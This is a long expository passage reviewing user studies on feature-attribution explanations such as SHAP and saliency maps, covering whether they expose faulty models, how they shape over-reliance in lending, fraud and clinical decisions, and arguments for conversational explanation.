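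However, the two tools explained different models. The SHAP charts described a gradient boosting model, because calculating SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long. The GAM users may have done better because their charts were clearer, because their model was simpler, or both. Comparing the two kinds of chart for a single GAM would separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the model. Both charts would contain nearly the same numbers, because a GAM, like the accounts scorecard, is additive.

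A GAM with one curve per feature also can't represent an interaction, such as late payments that matter only when credit use is high. If interactions affect repayment, a lender who insists on such a model will lose some accuracy.

The more serious limit is that people over-trusted the GAM too. The participant who said the spike at 38 made sense was looking at the model itself. The curve shows exactly what the model does at 38, but judging whether the model should do that takes knowledge of incomes and of how the data was prepared. A readable model helps once someone is suspicious, because a data scientist who doubts the spike can see exactly how much it adds to every 38-year-old's score, without wondering whether the explanation method produced the spike.

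### Whether faulty models look faulty

The planted problems were visible in the charts to anyone who looked closely, but other faults may not be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained image models with known faults and checked whether the attributions looked different. They compared 15 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients.

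| Fault | What the attribution maps showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo | The maps highlighted the background |
| 10% of the training images had the wrong label | Maps for these images looked much the same as maps from a model trained with the right labels |
| The upper layers of the network had lost their trained settings | Maps from some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed |
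| The model received images unlike those it was trained on | Some maps looked similar to those from a suitable model |

Attributions clearly revealed the first fault, a spurious correlation. A person who looked only at the maps could easily have missed the other faults.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models for identifying animals. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed the model predicted and an attribution map from one of three gradient methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

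The median rating for a sound model was 3 or 4, depending on the method. For the model trained on wrong labels, it was 1 or 2. People firmly rejected that model, mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They also used the predictions to reject the model with lost settings and the one that received unfamiliar dogs.

When participants assessed the model with the spurious background, most said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, whichever method produced it. But they were unsure what to do with this evidence. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model.

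Dog breeds may have made the predictions unusually easy to judge. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on predictions in a field they don't know. A loan officer can't look at an applicant and see whether she will repay, so the officer would have more reason to use the attributions and less ability to tell when they look wrong.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In that experiment, the fault filled the background of every picture, but a fault in medical images might be subtler. Suppose X-rays from one hospital carry a small printed tag, and this hospital treats most of the patients with a certain condition. A model can learn to detect the tag instead of the condition, and it will do well until it receives X-rays from other hospitals.

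Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with faults of this kind. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the added signal, they put it in images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

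When they explained a faulty model's prediction for an image with the tag, the maps usually highlighted the tag. But the maps for sound models often highlighted it too. The table shows how closely each method's maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
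|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it than when the model relied on it. An engineer who saw that map would probably reject a sound model. Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag in faulty models, but it was also among the most likely to highlight it in models that ignored it.

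An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may happen to choose images without it, and then no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such images and concluded that the methods did not reveal the fault, though their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps for hand X-rays were only weakly similar, so the fault had changed the maps. But an engineer normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with, and she couldn't tell from the difference between the maps that she should look for a tag. For blurred backgrounds, all of the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

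The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model, using either one of three kinds of explanation or predictions alone. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much the model's output depends on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag".

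| Median rating | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the possible signals and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point compared with predictions alone, to 3. That rating means the tester is undecided and may well let the model through.

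TCAV's success also depends on the user naming the tag before the method can measure anything. Someone who already suspects the tag could instead paste it into other images, as the researchers did. This tests the model directly by measuring how often the tag changes its answer, whereas a map shows one image at a time. *ExSum* (2022) notes that people who say a model relies on a watermark mean that it would do so for any image with one.

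### Later tests

Later work has mostly confirmed that attributions are unreliable for finding faults, with some exceptions. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reviewed earlier evaluations and found that attribution tools often struggled to beat trivial baselines. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the test with a known spurious correlation and found that a modified version of Integrated Gradients was the most promising method for showing the problem. Choosing a better method can help, at least when the researchers already know what the fault is.

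Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem either. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a benchmark in which researchers planted hidden triggers in an image model, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer. With the combined output of nine interpretability methods, members of the public picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The methods helped a good deal, but people still chose wrongly about half the time. In 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* still described an urgent need for methods that detect such faults and reduce their effect.

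The clearest success in exposing a flawed model comes from *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems. Its developers ranked the features of an early model by their average SHAP values. The columns they had used to define the labels, and altered copies of those columns, received 99.7% of the total importance. The model had reconstructed the labelling rule from its inputs. Its accuracy did not reveal this, because copying the rule produces excellent accuracy.

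This fault was easier to find than a hospital tag for three reasons. It affected every prediction, so it dominated a global ranking. The features had names, unlike a group of pixels. The developers had also written the labelling rule themselves, so they could recognise its columns at the top of the list. A data scientist who inherited the dataset without that knowledge might have found it reasonable for temperature and humidity to rank highest in a water-quality model.

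### Stopping at a good-enough answer

People often miss faults that are visible in a chart. Kaur, who led the 2020 study, proposed a reason with new co-authors in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024). They base their account on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited time, information and attention, so they rarely compare all the options. They satisfice, or take the first option that seems good enough. For example, someone ordering food through an app might pick a popular dish without reading the whole menu.

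On this account, an explanation chart is dangerous because it immediately gives data scientists a good-enough answer, so they can stop investigating as soon as the chart seems to make sense. Without it, they would have to explore the data to understand the model, and might notice that too many people in it are aged 38.

To test this, the researchers gave 119 practitioners the census data again, with the age error and the duplicated education feature. They assigned each person to one of five set-ups: one with no explanation tool, two with fixed charts (GAM or SHAP), and two with interactive dashboards (Microsoft's or Google's). The dashboards let people edit a case, compare groups and search for counterfactuals, which the researchers hoped would make them think more carefully. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

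| Set-up | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42.4% |
| Microsoft dashboard (GAM) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 40.9% |
| Google dashboard (SHAP) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 41.7% |

People without a tool took four to six times as long, and their accuracy was 15 to 18 percentage points higher. People with interactive dashboards were no more accurate than people with fixed charts and spent no more time, but they reported more effort, and some called the dashboards stressful or burdensome. People using the GAM again did not do meaningfully better than people using SHAP, which weakens the case that readable models protect people from over-reading.

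The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The group without a tool still had ready-made code for ranking features by importance, a link to software for explaining single predictions, and hints, one of which included a chart explaining a single prediction. The experiment therefore compared people who received finished explanations with people who had to do some work to get them. People in the second group wrote more code and read more documentation, and either could account for their better answers.

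The evidence for satisficing itself is also weaker than the difference in accuracy. The researchers wrote three of each question's five options to seem plausible, and counted one of those three and one other option as correct. Someone guessing at random would therefore choose a plausible option 60% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time. People with explanation tools chose plausible options 55% to 65% of the time and correct ones 41% to 44% of the time. Only the GAM group clearly did better than guessing, because it chose the plainly wrong option half as often as expected by chance.

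The participants may have settled for the first answer that looked right on the chart, as the theory predicts, but the results would look the same if many of them had rushed through the questions without thinking. Everyone received the same $25 gift card however well they did, so they had little reason to take more time. In either case, the charts didn't lead them to work carefully. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a different task, different questions or a large enough bonus for accuracy could change the results.

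The researchers also found that people with more correct answers tended to be less confident in those answers and more likely to think that the data contained errors. These correlations were modest, at about 0.3 or below in size, and don't show that doubt causes accuracy. The researchers suggest designing tools that require moderate effort, for instance by combining charts with writing code. The results from their group without a tool are encouraging, but they have not tested a tool designed this way.

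### Experts and novices

Experience with machine learning does not reliably stop people from over-reading the charts, so training alone may not fix the problem. In the 2020 survey, people with more experience rated the model less ready for use, but the pattern was far from consistent. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience, who was shown rearranged charts, saw no "red flags". In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict whether people satisficed, though more experienced people were slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart.

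*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists as they explored a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Participants had SHAP charts and a tutorial, thought aloud as they worked, and then answered ten questions. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. Their confidence was almost the same, at 5.95 for novices and 6.1 for experts out of 7.

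The two groups worked differently. Novices went quickly to the SHAP charts, studied them closely and returned to them before answering. They treated SHAP as ground truth and rarely checked it against the data. This is misuse as the 2020 study uses the term, even though it produced good scores.

Experts started from the purpose of the data and formed their own hypotheses. They skimmed the charts, wrote code to check them and often set them aside. One was troubled by not knowing whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. The doubt was reasonable, because a SHAP value is not a slope and the tutorial had apparently not made that clear. When a chart showed signs that the model had overfitted to a few unusual passengers, several experts wrongly blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model, and that SHAP had helped them to see it. The others dismissed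 the warning, and this kind of disuse can let a faulty model through.

The difference in scores isn't enough to show that novices are better. It is less than one question in ten, and Naqvi and colleagues report no significance test. Given how widely scores varied within each group, a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to about 21 in the novices'. Many of the questions were also about the charts themselves, which favours people who studied the charts. The experts' habits might have helped them more if the task had been to find a planted fault.

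The novice and expert labels are also uncertain. The researchers set the boundary at about 67% on a test of AI knowledge, then reclassified people whose interviews suggested a different level. Seven of the 11 novices had scored above the boundary, and one of the 12 experts had scored below it. Everyone was between 21 and 30, and three experts had six months or less of job experience, so the study can't show how someone with 20 years of practice would use SHAP.

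Even this small sample shows that people with more knowledge can make a different mistake from people with less, and the interviews explain how. Training that only makes people more sceptical could therefore lead them to stop using explanations instead of misusing them.

None of these studies tested training directly by assigning people to a course at random and checking whether they found more faults than people who had not taken it. The results do suggest that general experience or a printed tutorial is not enough, since most of the participants had one or both. A useful course would probably have to teach specific faults and how to test for each, such as counting the records at a suspicious value or pasting a tag into other images. Even that may not be enough, because people in the 2022 study who knew about the possible signals and used SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty model a median rating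 of 3, the same as people who had received no warning.

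## Reading an explanation as a reason to trust the decision

Even a sound model makes some wrong predictions. Suppose a loan officer at the bank makes the final decision on each application after seeing the model's recommendation and a SHAP chart. The model recommends refusing an applicant, and the chart has long bars for late payments and credit use. The officer finds these reasons sensible and refuses her. He has treated the chart as evidence that this particular recommendation is right.

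A feature-attribution chart can't show that a model's loan recommendation is right. If the model uses six features, two applicants with the same values for all six get identical charts, even if one would repay the loan and the other would default. The loan officer may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that an applicant missed her payments while she was in hospital. The chart can then help him see how much the recommendation depends on those payments, but he has to use his own knowledge of the applicant to correct it.

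### Appropriate reliance

A person relies on a model appropriately by following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fail:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance. They distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to follow it, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them.

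An explanation can make people agree with a model more often without making their decisions any better. Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them:

| | Without charts | With charts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right recommendations he follows (of 80) | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations he follows (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement with the model | 72 | 84 |
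| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

With the charts, he follows six more correct recommendations and six more wrong ones, so the gains and losses cancel. His over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations he follows, rises from 40% to 70%.

Accuracy can even rise while judgement gets worse. If the charts persuaded the officer to follow all 100 recommendations, he would make 80 correct decisions instead of 76, but he would no longer catch any of the model's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that the improvements earlier studies credited to explanations could have come from people following the model more often. In one of those studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the help of a model and its explanations, but they would have done better by copying the model, which was right 87.0%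 of the time.

Agreement may also be a coincidence, because the officer might have refused the applicant anyway. Therefore, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong.

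### An experiment with fraud analysts

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice among their eight Shapley variants matters to the people who read the charts. Their 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning and Shapley values well.

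For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's data. Most cases also included an explanation, which was a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short written reason for each. The cases without an explanation served as a control. Participants judged whether each case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

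The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, and those for clarity compare each explanation with the average one. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
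| From real records (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From real records, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From records that match the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From counterfactual cases | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From records with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The mean, conditional and counterfactual variants clearly raised confidence, but no variant reliably changed accuracy. If participants felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, for example, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to about 51%. These three effects remain significant after correcting for testing eight variants at once, but the last variant's odds ratio of 1.30 does not.

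The accuracy result is less precise than it looks. For the conditional variant, the reported standard error gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.68 to 1.44. For someone who was right 80% of the time without explanations, accuracy with them could be anywhere from 73% to 85%. The experiment therefore found no evidence that explanations improved decisions, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

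Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. That is plausible, but they did not report how often participants accepted wrong advice, and people can become more confident in a decision they would have made anyway. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19). They may have been following the model, but the cases that were hard for the model may also have been hard for people.

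Across all the cases, none of the standard measures of explanation quality predicted greater clarity or confidence. One such measure adds features back in order of importance and records how quickly the model regains its certainty. The variant that uses records with chosen outputs performed best on this measure and concentrated its attribution scores on the fewest features, yet participants found it confusing. Charts that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers commonly assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

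Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. A finding that explanations don't improve accuracy doesn't obviously help sell that software. The team has published the case-review measurements so that others can reanalyse them, but the fraud records remain private. The experiment included only five professional analysts, too few to show much about how professionals differ from other people.

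### Explanations of wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues had already measured how explanations affect people when the advice is wrong, which the fraud experiment did not. They recruited 1,626 people online and chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as a person, so that copying it would not be the best strategy. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the model classified 84% of the reviews correctly. The third task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the model answered 65% correctly.

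Everyone who had help saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually LIME highlights on the most influential words, while for the law questions it was a short argument written by a person. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and those judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right.

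On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, which was better than the model did alone. When they also saw highlights for the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. On the other tasks too, the model's advice improved accuracy overall, and adding explanations did not measurably improve it further.

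This average combines two opposite effects on the beer reviews and law questions. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the recommendation was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the charts did for the loan officer.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on this task were obvious, so participants learned from the feedback to rely on the model less. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies such learning as a neglected way to improve decisions people make with AI.

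They also tried showing evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. This made people agree with the model less often in those cases but did not improve their overall accuracy. Someone who rejects bad advice still has to find the right answer, and highlights may not help them find it.

A chart might persuade people simply by being there. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, using a placebo chart of random importance scores. They asked 796 people to judge which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately.

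| Correct choices | Random scores | SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| 19 numeric features | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| The same features plus eight others | 60.2% | 69.5% |

People who saw the random charts were right 60.2% of the time on the second dataset, even though the charts contained no useful information. The display also showed each model's error on the example, and always picking the model with the smaller error would have been right 50% of the time on the first dataset and 60% on the second. Participants probably did this, although the instructions told them not to. SHAP would seem to add almost 20 points on the second dataset if compared only with chance, but its benefit over the random-chart placebo looks more like nine points there and three on the first.

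### Doctors who see explained predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised study of how clinicians respond when a model's advice is systematically wrong. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from a normal model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw images that marked the areas each model had used.

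| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model |
|---|---:|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have helped a little, but even the top of that interval is well short of the full loss.

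These explanations did contain a warning. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A doctor who sees a highlight over a bone has to recognise it as a reason to doubt the prediction, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help.

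*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports a trial of SHAP displays in which 63 surgeons and physicians decided how much blood to prepare for operations, before and after seeing a system's recommendation. The researchers used "weight of advice" to measure how far the doctors moved towards the recommendation. If a doctor plans two units, the system recommends six and the doctor settles on four, the weight is 0.5 because the doctor has moved halfway.

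| Average weight of advice | Recommendation only | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Senior doctors (faculty) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Acceptance was highest when the SHAP chart came with an interpretation in clinical terms, although the differences among fellows were not significant. This shows that the added text was persuasive, but not that the doctors had become better at recognising good advice, since giving a recommendation a weight of 0.73 is desirable only if it is better than the doctor's own plan.

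SHAP and similar charts don't always make a model's advice more persuasive to doctors. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. AI advice strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions, so asking doctors is a poor way to measure that effect.

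British general practitioners were more reluctant to rely on an algorithm. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) describes a study in which they completely changed only 3% of their referral decisions in response to a cancer-risk algorithm, even though the changes that did occur brought their decisions closer to clinical guidelines. In a follow-up, a chart of feature weights did not improve their trust in the algorithm or their use of it. Under-reliance may have been a bigger problem than over-reliance for these doctors.

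Many medical evaluations can't distinguish appropriate reliance from persuasion:

- In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a prediction. The paper calls the survey results a strong validation, but the survey did not test whether the cardiologists trusted right predictions more than wrong ones.
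- *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all of the advice in the study was correct. Anything that made people more compliant would have raised their scores.
- In a thesis on explanations for COVID-19 admissions, Marta Orlowska found that clinicians complied with 86% of predictions although only 50% were correct. If both figures cover the same predictions, the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of every 50 wrong ones. The explanations may not have caused this, since the clinicians might have complied just as often without them.

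Even the studies that measure performance have mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies that compared explained with unexplained advice. Performance improved with explanations in five, was no different in six and got worse in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a carefully designed experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

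### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Under the right conditions, explanations can help people reject wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from a correct answer. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the advice.

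In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would see the mistake.

The researchers varied the effort and the reward:

- **Difficulty of the task:** Highlighted paths did not measurably reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but they did in large ones, which were hard to solve alone.
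- **Difficulty of the explanation:** When the path was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", over-reliance was about the same as with no explanation.
- **Visibility of the mistake:** When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.
- **Reward:** People over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

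In the large mazes, highlighted paths also made people more accurate overall. This result is evidence against the claim that people inevitably defer to a machine that explains its decisions.

Two conditions seem to separate this success from most of the failures. Checking the explanation has to be much easier than doing the task, and a failed check has to mean that the advice is wrong. A suggested path that goes through a wall meets both conditions, because people can see the wall on the screen and the route is impossible.

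A loan officer can read a SHAP chart quickly but has nothing on the screen to check it against, since nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. Neither an odd-looking bar nor an ordinary-looking chart shows whether the recommendation is right. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were in a slightly better position, because a highlight over irrelevant bone was a real sign of a problem. But recognising it took expertise, and the diagnosis was still hard to make without the model.

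The conditions are a reasonable hypothesis, not an established rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled the explanations, so every wrong one contained a visible error, which no attribution method guarantees. They also applied their account to earlier experiments whose results were already known. A stronger test would vary how much effort checking takes in a real task such as lending.

Explanations may also help people decide which tasks to delegate. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could hand prediction tasks over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of its overall logic became better at judging their own ability to do each task, and so delegated more often and more effectively. The experts did not have to check individual recommendations, and the explanation was global, so the result is not evidence for SHAP charts of single cases.

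Pooling the experiments has not reversed the general picture. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies with 4,589 participants to investigate why some find benefits and others find little effect or harm. Earlier meta-analyses found that people did better with an explained AI than on their own, but one found no effect when it compared explained advice with the same kind of advice unexplained. Most of the benefit therefore apparently comes from the prediction. An average across such different tasks could still hide a benefit in the few where explanations make mistakes easy to see.

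### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept advice because checking it is too much trouble, a designer can change the order of events instead of the explanation. One approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Hospitals do this with checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated the carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

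Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three worked about equally well:

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
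| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did even better on those cases, so forcing removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, so a gain of 19 points on those cases alone would have added almost five points overall. The averages imply that accuracy on the other cases fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. People who stopped to think apparently rejected some good advice as well as bad. Forcing people to stop and think is therefore most useful where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might when deciding whether to operate.

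Participants also rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for immediate advice, but they did not find the task itself more difficult. Across the experiment, people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction could easily pick the one that causes the most over-reliance.

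Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thought, and found that the answer depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct identification of the ingredient to replace from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 9% to 26% among the others. Only the first group improved significantly on the complete answer, which included the best replacement, rising from 2% to 11%.

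Recent work with doctors supports asking people for their own judgement before showing them an explanation. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images, with either an AI prediction alone or a prediction with written explanations or similar images. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, and that people relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view.

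Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people to decide before they see the model's advice, because this makes reliance easier to measure. But asking for a decision first is also one of the three forcing methods that Buçinca and colleagues found to reduce over-reliance. A loan officer who sees the recommendation and the chart as soon as he opens an application may therefore over-rely on the model more than participants in those experiments did.

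## The case for explanation as a conversation

Asking the loan officer to decide before he sees the chart doesn't change what he can learn from it. The chart doesn't show whether the applicant would have passed with two late payments instead of three, so he has to guess or ask a data scientist to run the model again. Some researchers therefore want explanation to work more like a conversation, in which a person can ask questions and follow up on the answers. They call this a dialogue explanation, in contrast to a static chart or list.

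### How people explain things to each other

The theory behind the proposal comes mostly from psychology and philosophy. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers had missed:

- **People ask for contrasts.** Someone who asks why an event happened usually means "why this instead of that?", even if they leave the alternative unsaid.
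- **People select causes.** They rarely expect a complete list. They pick one or two causes, and their biases affect which ones.
- **People prefer causes to probabilities.** A statistical pattern doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a reason for the pattern.
- **People explain to someone.** They fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

A SHAP chart explains a contrast, but often not the one the reader has in mind. The refused applicant's chart explains why she scored 0.42 instead of the average, 0.60. She probably wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and she was only 0.08 below the approval threshold. If she asks why the bank refused her but approved her sister, the right comparison is her sister's record. The bank could calculate a different chart for each question by changing the background data, but it would first have to find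 out what she wants to know.

Miller builds on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argued that explanations follow the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice had set out these rules in 1975 as four maxims. The right-hand column applies them to the loan example:

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | What it would ask of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Don't say that paying down her cards would get her the loan unless someone has run the model to check |
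| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | Leave out the loan amount, which added only 0.01 |
| Relation | Be relevant | Compare her with people who passed, if that is what she asked about |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Say what −0.11 measures |

Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims, and they draw conclusions from that assumption. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted a student's grades. Some knew only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also received irrelevant details about him, and their predictions were less extreme, apparently because they assumed that the details mattered. In a follow-up, the researchers told some people that the details were picked at random, and the effect disappeared.

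This suggests one reason people over-read charts. An applicant who receives a chart from her bank may assume that the bank chose its contents to help her, and so read a long bar for credit use as a hint about what to change. This link is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments was reading an attribution chart. But Miller warns designers to consider what people might wrongly infer from an explanation that is literally correct.

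Conversation in this sense does not require words, so a chatbot is only one way to build a conversational explanation. Miller points out that someone could ask a question by clicking on part of a picture and get another picture as the answer.

### Building an explanation together

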